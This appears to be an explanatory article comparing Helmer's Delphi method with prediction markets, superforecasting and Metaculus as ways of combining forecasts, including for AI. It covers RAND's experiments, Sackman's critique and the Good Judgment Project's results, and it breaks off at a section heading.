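# Helmer's Delphi method compared with prediction markets and superforecasting for forecasting AI

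## How Delphi, prediction markets, superforecasting and Metaculus combine judgments

In the Delphi method, an organizer sends a panel of experts the same questionnaire, summarizes their answers, sends them the summary and asks the questions again. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that advised the US Air Force. In 1964 Helmer and the engineer Theodore Gordon used it to forecast, among other things, when a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test. Forecasts of artificial intelligence now also come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events; from superforecasters, whom researchers choose for their record of accuracy; and from Metaculus, a website that pools the probabilities of thousands of forecasters. Each method combines differing individual judgments into a single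 number. The methods differ in whose judgments they use, what participants learn about one another's views, and how they calculate the final number.

### Helmer and the first Delphi exercise

Helmer was a mathematician who had emigrated from Germany. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, he persuaded the head of RAND's mathematics department to involve social scientists in its research. The Air Force had questions that neither theory nor experiment could answer, and the only people who could help were specialists who disagreed with each other.

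Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, divided the information available to a decisionmaker into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it; speculation, which has almost none; and opinion, a broad middle ground where any given claim has some basis but also a fair chance of being false. He complained that analysts of the time based their calculations on whatever good data they had and left the rest to somebody's "judgment" or "wisdom", for which no standards existed. He and Helmer wanted a procedure for using opinion that other analysts could repeat and check.

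Before Delphi, RAND had tried purely statistical ways of combining judgments. One early project looked for the best way to combine horse-racing handicappers' published tips, which could be checked against the next day's results. These studies found that precise forecasts and well-informed forecasters did slightly better, but Dalkey reported that the differences mostly disappeared once researchers combined individual estimates into a group forecast. Delphi added a controlled way for experts to respond to one another before researchers combined their estimates.

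In the first Delphi study, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs, roughly the size of those dropped on Japan, the Soviet Union would need to cut US munitions output by three-quarters. *Making a risky decision without data to guide you* (Mukherjee, 2017) lists the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The organizers supplied data on production and the location of targets, and ran five rounds about a week apart. Estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs on the first questionnaire and from 167 to 360 by the end, so the ratio of the highest to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2. The median rose from 200 to 276.

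The rise in the median matters as much as the narrowing of the estimates. If the panelists had simply drifted toward the middle of the group, the median would have stayed near 200. Presumably the data and reasoning that passed between rounds changed their estimates. Nobody could check whether the new estimates were closer to the truth, and Mukherjee points out that the experts may have talked to each other during the week-long gaps, or may have agreed on a number that was wrong.

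RAND kept the study secret for about ten years. Heise online dates the original report to November 1951, while Dalkey dated the introduction of repeated rounds with feedback to 1953. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave the public account in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describing the aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Helmer left RAND in 1968 and founded the Institute for the Future with Gordon and the computer scientist Paul Baran, partly to improve the method.

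### What Delphi takes from a committee and what it removes

People usually pool opinions by meeting in person. Dalkey thought these meetings went wrong for reasons that psychologists had documented well by the 1960s, and he matched each of Delphi's defining features to one of those reasons.

Anonymity limits the influence of dominant individuals. The person who talks most sways a committee most, and Dalkey saw very little correlation between how much people talk and how much they know. In a Delphi exercise, panelists answer by questionnaire. The organizer knows who wrote what, but *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) specifies that the organizer must pass opinions on to the group without naming who gave them.

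Controlled feedback is meant to reduce what Dalkey called noise, talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group and has little to do with the problem. Between rounds, panelists receive only a summary of the previous answers, typically the median and the quartile range (the middle half of the answers), and then answer again.

Delphi uses a statistical group answer to reduce pressure to conform. The organizer computes this answer, normally as the median of the last round, so panelists don't have to agree as committee members usually do. Their final views may still differ widely, and every panelist's opinion counts in the result, including the opinions of those who still disagree with the majority.

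The case for the median rests partly on logic, because the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel. If the true value lies above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median, which is at least half the panel, is at least as far from the truth. The same reasoning applies if the true value lies below it. The mean has a similar guarantee, since its error can never exceed the average error of the individual answers. Dalkey rightly called this a very weak statement. It shows that an organizer who can't tell good experts from bad ones loses nothing, on average, by pooling their answers, but it gives no reason to run a second round.

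Anonymity is an imperfect defense against conformity, because the feedback shows each panelist where the majority stands. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967; the author is Helmer, under his full surname) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which only panelists whose answers fall outside the quartile range must defend or reconsider them. Asking for reasons can bring out something that an outlier may know and the others have missed, but it also makes holding an unusual view more work than giving it up. A panel can therefore converge because its members learned something or because some of them got tired, and the final spread looks the same in both cases.

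Delphi also assumes that the panelists should be experts, which Dalkey's list leaves out. Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that in fields without exact laws, an expert's trained sense of what is likely is itself evidence. In practice, organizers pick panelists by profession and reputation, as with the economists and engineers in the bombing study, and seldom by how often their earlier forecasts came true. In *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (2007), Green, Armstrong and Graefe, who strongly advocate Delphi, recommend five to twenty experts and think modest expertise is usually enough. They also warn that if panelists are misinformed, the procedure will "add only confidence to their ignorance".

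### How a prediction market forms a price

A prediction market combines judgments through trading, without Delphi's panel or organizer's summary. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays a fixed sum, such as $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. They post the prices at which they would buy or sell, and a trade takes place when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. The price of the latest trade serves as the group's forecast. Green and colleagues give the example of a contract that would pay $1 if Britain withdrew more than half its troops from Iraq before the end of 2007. It last traded at 22 cents, a forecast probability of 22%.

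The reading works because of what traders stand to gain. Take someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and sees the contract on sale at 70 cents. If she buys and the event happens, she makes 30 cents; if it does not, she loses 70. By her own estimate the purchase is worth

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 24 − 14 = 10 cents,

which is just the gap between her probability and the price. Her buying pushes the price up, and she has a reason to go on until it reaches 80 cents or she has staked as much as she dares. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% has the same 10-cent reason to sell at 70. The price settles where the two sides balance. When news breaks, whoever hears it first can profit by trading on it, so the price can move within minutes, with no need to wait for a new round.

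A price is thus an average of traders' beliefs weighted by money. The weighting is exact if all traders stake whatever makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run, in which case the price equals the mean of their probabilities, each weighted by that trader's wealth. In real markets, fees and the cost of tying up money until the contract pays discourage trades that would correct a small error, and that cost is large for an event decades away. Green and colleagues add that a market with few traders gives people little reason to reveal what they know, that speculators can try to manipulate the price, and that traders sometimes mistake a random movement for news and follow it. Traders also have no reason to explain their trades, so two of them may spend a week finding the same fact, and a reader who sees a price of 22 cents doesn't learn the reasons behind it.

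A harder limit on prediction markets is that they can't pay out until somebody rules on whether the event happened, so they need resolution criteria fixed in advance. A Delphi panel can still answer a vague question.

### The Good Judgment Project

Superforecasting came out of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. University teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for several hundred questions about world politics and economics. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited several thousand volunteers, most of them with no professional stake in the subject.

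The contest used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. (The project itself reported an older version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.) Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If you believe an event has probability q and report p, your expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

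Because the researchers had scores, they could select forecasters by record, whereas a Delphi organizer has to rely on reputation. After each season they took roughly the most accurate 2% of forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them together in teams of about a dozen. They also trained people with a short online course, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for common biases. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams whose members could read each other's forecasts, argue on a message board and share links. A Delphi purist would object to those teams because members knew who had said what. The project relied on scores and on coaching in how to disagree to keep the most forceful members from dominating.

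To combine the forecasts, the project's statisticians dropped or discounted old ones and averaged the rest, giving more weight to people who had good records or updated often. They then extremized the average, which means they moved it away from 50%.

### Metaculus

Metaculus, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, borrows from all of these designs. Anyone can sign up and assign probabilities to questions with published resolution criteria. Forecasters don't buy shares or stake money, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* contrasts this with Kalshi and Polymarket, two large real-money exchanges. Forecasters can revise their probabilities until a question closes, and many explain their reasoning in comments.

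Metaculus's headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a median weighted toward recent forecasts. Metaculus uses only each person's latest active forecast, numbers these from oldest (1) to newest (n), and gives number k a weight proportional to e^√k. The weighted median is the value with half the total weight on either side. With 100 forecasters, the ten most recent carry more than two fifths of the weight, so about √n people have to forecast or update before the figure shifts much. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. Metaculus also excludes bots from its aggregates by default.

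When a question opens, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while so that the earliest answers do not anchor the later ones. As in Delphi's first round, everyone answers before seeing the group's forecast. Afterwards, anyone can see the running median and copy it, so many tournament questions keep it hidden for a long time.

The Community Prediction does not take forecasters' track records into account. Until November 2024, Metaculus also published the Metaculus Prediction, which used a statistical model to weight and calibrate users. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction, so the weighting improved accuracy very little for a crowd of that size.

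Metaculus scores forecasters by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. This logarithmic score is proper, like the Brier score, but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a person who believes 80% and reports 80% can expect 28 points on the site's rescaled version. Reporting 90% lowers the expected score to 21, and reporting 99% makes it negative. Scores accumulate over the whole time a forecast stands, so forecasters gain more by being right early. Tournament prizes depend on how far a person beats the other forecasters.

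| | Delphi | Prediction market | Good Judgment Project | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Experts whom the organizer invites | Anyone willing to trade | Volunteers; the top 2% or so become superforecasters | Anyone who signs up |
| What they see of others' views | Median and quartile range of the last round, often with unsigned reasons | The price | In teams, each other's forecasts and reasons | The Community Prediction, after a hidden period, and comments |
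| When they may revise | Between rounds | Whenever the market is open | Until the question closes | Until the question closes |
| How answers are combined | Median of the final round | Balance of buying and selling | Average weighted by record and recency, then extremized | Median weighted by recency |
| What rewards accuracy | Nothing in the method itself | Profit | Brier scores, leaderboards, promotion to superforecaster | Logarithmic scores, leaderboards, medals, prizes |

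The bottom row shows the biggest difference between Delphi and its successors. A Delphi panelist faces no penalty for answering carelessly or shading an answer to suit an employer. This is clearly a defect for questions that will resolve within a year or two. The difference is smaller for a question about 2060, because the other methods' rewards are so distant.

### Five judgments, combined in different ways

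Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 60, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The median, which is the usual Delphi result, is 70%. It would still be 70% if the most confident person had said 99%. This protects the group against a crank, but it also discards what a well-informed outlier knows. A market of five traders with these estimates and equal wealth, betting as in the simplified case above, would reach a price of 72 cents, the mean of their estimates.

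The Metaculus rule gives different results depending on the order in which forecasts arrive. If they arrived in the order listed, with 90% the newest, the weighted median is 80%. If they arrived in reverse, it is 60%. Five forecasts are far too few for this rule, which suits questions with a steady flow of forecasters, but the gap shows how much more weight it gives to newer forecasts.

The Good Judgment Project's approach converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The five log-odds are 0.41, 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. Their average is 1.05, which converts back to about 74%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 multiplies the average by 1.5, to 1.57, which converts back to about 83%.

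Five people whose average is in the low seventies can reasonably be 83% sure jointly, because each may know something the others don't. If all five had read the same report, their differences would be noise, and 74% would be a sensible summary. If each had started from even odds and found a separate, independent piece of evidence, the right procedure would be to add their log-odds instead of averaging them, which gives more than 99%. Real groups share some of their evidence, so they fall somewhere between these two cases. The factor of 1.5 is a guess at where they fall, and the project's statisticians tuned their factor on questions that had already resolved.

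The gamble shows up in the scores.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Extremized, 83% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Extremizing improves the score by 0.06 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.20 when it does not. It therefore helps on average only if events of this kind happen more than about 76% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Extremizing will worsen the score of a group that is overconfident or whose members all rely on the same mistaken source.

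Delphi panelists read each other's reasons between rounds, so they have more evidence in common by the last round, and their combined forecast should need less extremizing than in the first. Similarly, Tetlock's team found that extremizing helped ordinary forecasters far more than it helped the superforecaster teams, who had already pooled what they knew.

How well the pooling works depends on what the person at 90% does. Her estimate is outside the quartile range of 60 to 80%, so a Delphi organizer would ask her to explain it. If she writes down a good reason, the others may raise their estimates, and the median may rise too. If she decides that explaining is not worth the trouble and drops to 80%, the panel looks more united, but the median stays at 70% and the others never learn what she knew. A prediction market trader with the same belief would also keep her reasons to herself, but she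 would buy, and the price would rise.

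## Controlled experiments on Delphi, group discussion and markets

In 1968 Dalkey's team at RAND paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate almanac figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Because the experimenters knew the right answers, they could measure what students with unusual estimates did after seeing the group's median. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to guess sensibly, and Dalkey thought experts giving opinions were in the same position.

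### Anonymous feedback against discussion

In the first comparison, Dalkey split ten graduate students who were working at RAND for the summer into two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and another ten by four rounds of questionnaires, which members filled out in separate cubicles. The groups used opposite methods on each question, so every question was answered both ways. The discussions were more orderly than most meetings, because a randomly chosen leader had the group list everything it knew, work out several routes to an estimate and then try to agree. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7. If the two methods were equally accurate, the questionnaires would do at least this well by chance about 13% of the time, so this result proves little on its own.

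In the second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and gave a third answer. Feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. Discussion then improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

The most lopsided result came from R. M. Campbell's 1966 doctoral dissertation at UCLA, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices, and groups free to work however they liked were more accurate on 2. Campbell then had the groups discuss four or five of the indices face to face, which made most of the Delphi groups' answers worse and most of the other groups' answers better.

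Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critical report that RAND itself published, argued that both researchers had compared Delphi with weak alternatives. Campbell's discussion groups had no leader and had to keep to a timetable copied from the Delphi rounds, while Dalkey picked leaders at random. Economic indices also tend to move together, so 16 of them amount to fewer than 16 independent tests. These are fair objections. In at least one study, by Farquhar in 1970, face-to-face groups did better than Delphi at estimating a complex software job, although OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, noted that the difference was not statistically significant.

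### Who changes their answer

To test whether answering twice helps by itself, Dalkey had two groups reconsider their answers without feedback on the group's views. Their medians worsened slightly more often than they improved. In a third round, the same people saw the median. One group then improved on nine questions and worsened on five, while the other improved on six and worsened on six. Dalkey called this a definite improvement, which overstates the result. His case for feedback rests more on the whole series of experiments.

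| What happened between two answers | Median improved | Unchanged | Median worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking without feedback, two groups | 13 | 11 | 16 |
| Discussion in twos and threes, after feedback | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Feedback of median and quartiles, all groups | 89 | 80 | 51 |

The further a person's first answer was from the median, the more likely they were to change it. Dalkey called people who kept their answers holdouts and people who changed them swingers. Holdouts clustered near the median, and their first answers were on average closer to the truth than the swingers'.

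This pattern can improve a group's average without anyone learning a new fact, because the less accurate people move toward the group average while the more accurate people stay put. Suppose the true figure is 110, half the group are holdouts whose answers average 100, and the other half are swingers whose answers average 40. The group average is 70. If the swingers move halfway toward it, to 55, the group average rises to 77.5.

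A median is harder to shift, because it moves only if some people cross it. Dalkey found that among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He described a strong pull on each person toward the median and a weaker pull toward the true answer, and said he could not explain the weaker one. Perhaps people who see that others disagree recheck what they know, and those with the worst-founded guesses find the most to correct. But when a group's first median was very accurate, the second round tended to move it away from the truth.

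### Agreement grows faster than accuracy

Almanac questions, unlike forecasting questions, already have answers when they are asked. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) tested whether this difference changed the results. In May 1969, Dalkey and Brown put 151 UCLA students into eight groups and asked them about events between a few weeks and six months away. The questions included how many planes hijackers would divert to Cuba that summer and how many minutes the first American astronaut to leave the landing module would spend on the Moon.

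The researchers later found usable answers to 32 of their 40 questions. Four groups had answered each question, which gave 128 group medians to check. Between the two rounds, 45 medians improved, 69 stayed the same and 14 got worse. Of the medians that moved, 76% moved closer to the truth, compared with 60% for a similar set of almanac questions, so Delphi evidently worked for forecasts as well as for known facts.

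The improvements were small, however. Dalkey and Brown measured error as

|ln(group median / true answer)|,

which is 0 for a perfect answer, about 0.69 if the median is double or half the true figure, and 1 if it is wrong by a factor of 2.7. Average error fell from 1.00 to 0.96 in the four groups that gave single estimates, and from 0.92 to 0.89 in the four that also gave low and high figures. An error of 0.96 still means missing by a factor of 2.6. On the Moon question the groups missed by a factor of about five.

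Disagreement shrank far more than error did, which Dalkey and Brown called overconvergence. They divided each question's error by the spread of the answers (their standard deviation, on the same logarithmic scale). This ratio rose on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. If the median had not moved, the error would have stayed the same, and a rise of that size would mean that the spread had fallen to about 56% of its first-round value.

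Because of overconvergence, a narrow range in a panel's final round can't be taken as evidence of accuracy. In the first round people answer independently, so a narrow spread is a sign that their knowledge leads them to similar answers. Groups that disagreed more in that round tended to be further off, with a correlation between spread and error of 0.63 for the forecasts and 0.39 for almanac questions. After feedback, the spread also reflects how readily people move toward a number they have just seen. An organizer who wants to show how uncertain a panel is should therefore publish the first-round range.

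People can still be overconfident when they forecast with whole probability distributions. In Brown's *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, 31 people forecast in July 1970 what various quantities would be that December. The true values tended to fall in the tails of their distributions, where they had put little probability. Only four people scored better than the group's combined forecast.

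### Reasons, facts and anonymity

Dalkey found no benefit from circulating outliers' reasons. When he first compared Delphi with discussion, the Delphi panelists saw one another's reasons, and their answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. He then gave written reasons to one group but not to a control group, and the reasons did not improve accuracy.

Dalkey's explanation was that the students could offer each other only more opinions. Dalkey and Brown reported separate RAND experiments that support this explanation. When experimenters gave groups one relevant hard fact before the second round, average error fell from 1.28 to 0.81 (37%), compared with a fall from 1.20 to 1.14 (5%) in control groups that saw only the usual statistics. If reasons help a panel, they probably help most when they contain facts that the other members lack, and students guessing almanac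 figures seldom had such facts.

Feedback can also mislead panelists. O'Brien cited three studies in which researchers gave panelists invented first-round results, and the panelists' second answers moved toward the invented figures. An organizer who summarizes answers badly or dishonestly can therefore shift the group's answers.

Anonymity is central to Delphi, but the evidence on its effects is thin. OBrien counted 19 studies from 1936 to 1974 that compared signed and unsigned questionnaires, and 13 of them found no difference. But those studies tested anonymity from the researcher, whereas Delphi keeps panelists anonymous to one another. Dalkey's experiments don't isolate the effect of anonymity either, because his discussion groups differed from his questionnaire groups in several ways. Their members talked, knew who was speaking and, in the first experiment, had to try to agree on one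 answer. Any of these differences could have made the discussion groups less accurate.

### Delphi, meetings and markets on the same task

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi outperformed a statistical average of individual judgments in 12 studies, did worse in 2 and tied in 2. It outperformed ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies, did worse in 1 and tied in 2. They found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured group methods.

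RAND's figures suggest that many of the wins were small, which a count of wins does not show. Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi*, had also warned that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original idea, partly because experimenters did not control how much panelists knew relative to one another. If all the panelists know roughly the same amount, the group can learn little from its best-informed members.

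In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) tested all four methods on the same task. They recruited 227 people and formed 11 groups for each method. In a nominal group, people write down their views alone, hold a structured discussion, and then make their judgments privately. Every group answered ten factual questions, giving each answer as a percentage.

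Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and equally accurate on eight. Prediction markets were less accurate than meetings on three questions and more accurate on none. Delphi was also more accurate than the simple average of the estimates people gave before interacting, while markets and nominal groups improved little on that average. Participants preferred talking in person to working through a computer. They liked the markets least and found them the hardest to use.

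The experiment was a weak test of a market's main strength, which is drawing out information that only some traders have. No participant held a piece of the answer that the others lacked, and with 227 people in 44 groups, each market had only about five traders. The result does suggest that a handful of people with similar information would gain little from setting up a market, but it is poor evidence about a market with hundreds of traders following the news.

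### Sackman's critique and Helmer's defense

Sackman objected to much more than the design of Dalkey's and Campbell's experiments. After examining about 150 Delphi studies, he concluded that companies and governments should stop using the conventional method until experiments had established its value.

Sackman thought that "expert" meant almost nothing in these studies. Organizers rarely said how they had chosen panelists or what qualified them, and they could easily fill a panel with acquaintances or interested parties. He cited press reports about a Delphi study of safe asbestos exposure, done for a US government agency, in which only one member of the health panel had no financial tie to the asbestos industry. He also collected studies in which experts and laypeople made much the same forecasts. In one, 25 housewives and 26 specialists largely agreed about the future of communications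 in the home. Sackman had also asked his own students to rank the computing advances in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study by when they expected them to arrive, and their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the experts'.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the students answered about six years later, as Sackman acknowledged, and agreeing with experts is different from being as accurate as they are. Still, RAND's results give his complaint some support. Dalkey found that students who rated themselves more knowledgeable were no more accurate than the whole group, so an organizer can't rely on self-ratings to identify the experts on a panel.

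Sackman's second complaint was that Delphi produces artificial agreement. He compared it to a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room watched a fixed point of light that seemed to drift. Alone, they gave widely different estimates of how far it moved. In groups, their estimates converged within about three rounds. The comparison explains overconvergence well, but not all of RAND's data. In Dalkey's experiments, medians that changed moved toward the true answer more often than away from it. For a long-range forecast, nobody can tell at the time whether estimates have converged on the true answer or only on each other.

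His third complaint was that almost nobody checked Delphi forecasts against events. He thought success on almanac questions was no reason to trust forecasts of complex events decades away. He also thought panelists' answers were mostly snap judgments. When he timed himself as a panelist in two Delphi studies, he spent one to two minutes on each question.

According to OBrien, Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to responses in 1975. Helmer conceded that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and needed more research, but maintained that experiments showed it was slightly better than other procedures.

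Helmer's broader defense was that planners have no better option. In *Problems in futures research* (1977), he argued that the study of the future has to rely on expert judgment. In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977), he added that a planner who refuses to use forecasts will rely on private, unstated ones, and that a forecast is useful if it separates uncertainty that more work could remove from uncertainty that nobody can avoid. He also cited a survey at the Institute for the Future as evidence of accuracy. It found that about 60% of the events to which earlier Delphi panels gave a 60% chance of happening by the time of the survey had happened.

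This kind of evidence answers Sackman's third complaint better than any almanac experiment could. But Helmer did not say how many events the survey covered, and Sackman had already objected to a similar check in which pooled opinion also decided whether the forecasts had come true. In the same year, *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) described a less favorable check, in which researchers went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study. They found that its forecasts had been too optimistic and that many of the contributors were disillusioned with the whole project. OBrien reviewed the dispute a year later and judged that Delphi was still unproven after a quarter of a century of use.

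### From students to experts on AI

The student experiments are most informative about how people respond to a group. Students moved their answers toward the group's median on both factual questions and forecasts. There is no obvious reason why AI researchers would not do the same, although those with a public position to defend might hold out longer. A Delphi panel on AI will probably agree more in its last round than its members' knowledge justifies.

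The experiments are much weaker evidence of how far feedback would improve such a panel's accuracy. Dalkey allowed no new information into his sessions, and he found that students did best with about 30 seconds per question, whereas AI experts may have spent years on theirs. Some experts also know things that others don't, such as unpublished results or what a particular company plans to build, and the RAND groups that received a hard fact improved far more than those that saw only a median. Delphi could therefore help experts more than it helped students, if those with private information are willing to write it down.

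Feedback can mislead a panel when most of its members share a mistake. It worked for the students partly because those near the median tended to be closer to the truth. If most researchers in a field make the same error, so do those near the median, and the few who are right face the most pressure to change their answers. Real panels also lose members between rounds, which seldom happens in laboratory experiments with paid students. OBrien mentions one Delphi study that lost about 80% of its participants. Sackman cites another whose dropouts were considerably more critical of the study than those who stayed, so a panel can also become more united because its dissenters have left.

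## What scored tournaments show about experts, superforecasters and markets

RAND's experimenters did not choose their students for past accuracy. The Good Judgment Project kept its volunteers' scores over four years, so it could test which forecasters do better and what an organizer can do to help.

### Training, teams and selection

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years, from September 2011 to April 2013. Participants gave probabilities on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, some took a course in imagining alternative scenarios, and some had no training. Within each training condition,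 some worked alone, some worked alone but could see how everyone else's forecasts were distributed, and some joined teams of up to 25 who exchanged news and arguments online.

People who saw only the distribution were much like Delphi panelists who see a median and quartile range but no reasons. The table gives average Brier scores on the project's doubled scale, where always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

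| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, saw others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, saw others' forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Year 1, team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 1, team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
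| Year 2, alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle of the period when a question was open, training lowered a lone forecaster's score by 0.04 (lower is more accurate), seeing the distribution lowered it by 0.01, and joining a team lowered it by 0.07. These averages are rough because people chose which questions to answer. After the researchers adjusted for that, people who saw the distribution were clearly more accurate than those who worked alone without it, and teams were clearly more accurate than both.

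So numerical feedback of the kind Delphi uses helps on real forecasts, but most of the benefit of belonging to a group seems to come from what members tell each other. Unlike Dalkey's students, the project's volunteers had months to find facts worth sharing. But the benefit can't all be credited to discussion, because team members also received coaching in how to criticize forecasts and saw a score for their team.

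In the second year, the researchers took the 60 best forecasters, five from each of the first year's groups (including the prediction-market groups), and put them in five teams of twelve. These superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week, when far more news was available. They did not fall back toward the average, as they would have if their first-year success had been luck.

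It is less clear how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent. All 60 went into elite teams, so nobody knows how they would have done in ordinary ones. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in regular teams.

Even good methods fail on some questions. One was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. Then in December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

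### Markets against scored polls

The project also compared prediction markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and receive Brier scores. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), a study led by the psychologist Pavel Atanasov, covered 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a play-money market, forecast alone, or forecast in teams. They excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

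Whether the polls or the market were more accurate depended on how the poll forecasts were combined. In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the polls. Team polls beat the market only after the statisticians discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov said the polls had 10 to 20% less error than the market.

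The adjusted comparison is fairer because a market price already includes some of the same adjustments. Traders who are often right end up with more money to bet, and the price reflects current trades. A simple average gives careful and careless forecasters equal weight, and counts a two-month-old forecast as much as a new one. Delphi's median also weights all forecasters equally, but it doesn't mix old and new forecasts because all panelists answer in the same round.

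*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared a market's prices with probabilities stated by the same traders. Once combined, the stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the prices.

Part of the markets' defeat came from how the project had built them. In an ordinary exchange, a trader on an obscure question may find nobody to take the other side of a bet. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, tested an alternative devised by the economist Robin Hanson, in which a program always stands ready to trade. It sets the price of a "yes" share that pays $100 at

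100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares traded, and b controls how fast the price moves. With b at 250, the project's setting, a person who buys the first 100 "yes" shares moves the price from $50 to $59.87. On 147 questions, Hanson's design scored 0.211 and the ordinary exchange 0.245, with more than 600 randomly assigned traders in each. The ordinary exchange did worst on questions with few traders.

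In the final season the researchers ran Hanson's markets and team polls side by side, with superforecasters and ordinary participants in separate groups. The Brier scores cover 136 questions.

| | Ordinary participants | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls, weighted and extremized | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |
| Team polls, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |

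Using superforecasters lowered the score by about 0.045. Using polls instead of markets lowered it by about 0.015, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the superforecasters already active in the previous season chose between the market and the polls themselves, so the right-hand column is weaker evidence for comparing the two methods than the left-hand column, where assignment was random. Atanasov and colleagues also closed much of the remaining gap between the two elite groups with a simple correction. They extremized the superforecasters' market prices by a factor that had worked the season before, which lowered the score from 0.173 to 0.161.

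Choosing the right people mattered more than any formula for combining forecasts. A simple average of the forecasts from two superforecaster teams scored 0.176, better than the forecasts of 430 ordinary participants with the full statistical treatment. The two teams had 24 to 28 people in total, not many more than a large Delphi panel.

Delphi organizers could select on the same basis, but they would need scores. Atanasov found that people who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate, much as Dalkey had found with students' self-ratings. Atanasov thought a record on about twenty questions was enough to be useful, though it is still a noisy guide. Among ordinary poll participants, rankings in one season correlated at only 0.38 with rankings in the next. Among traders the correlation was 0.20, presumably because one large lucky bet can give a trader a high ranking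 for the season.

### Experts and superforecasters in the same tournament

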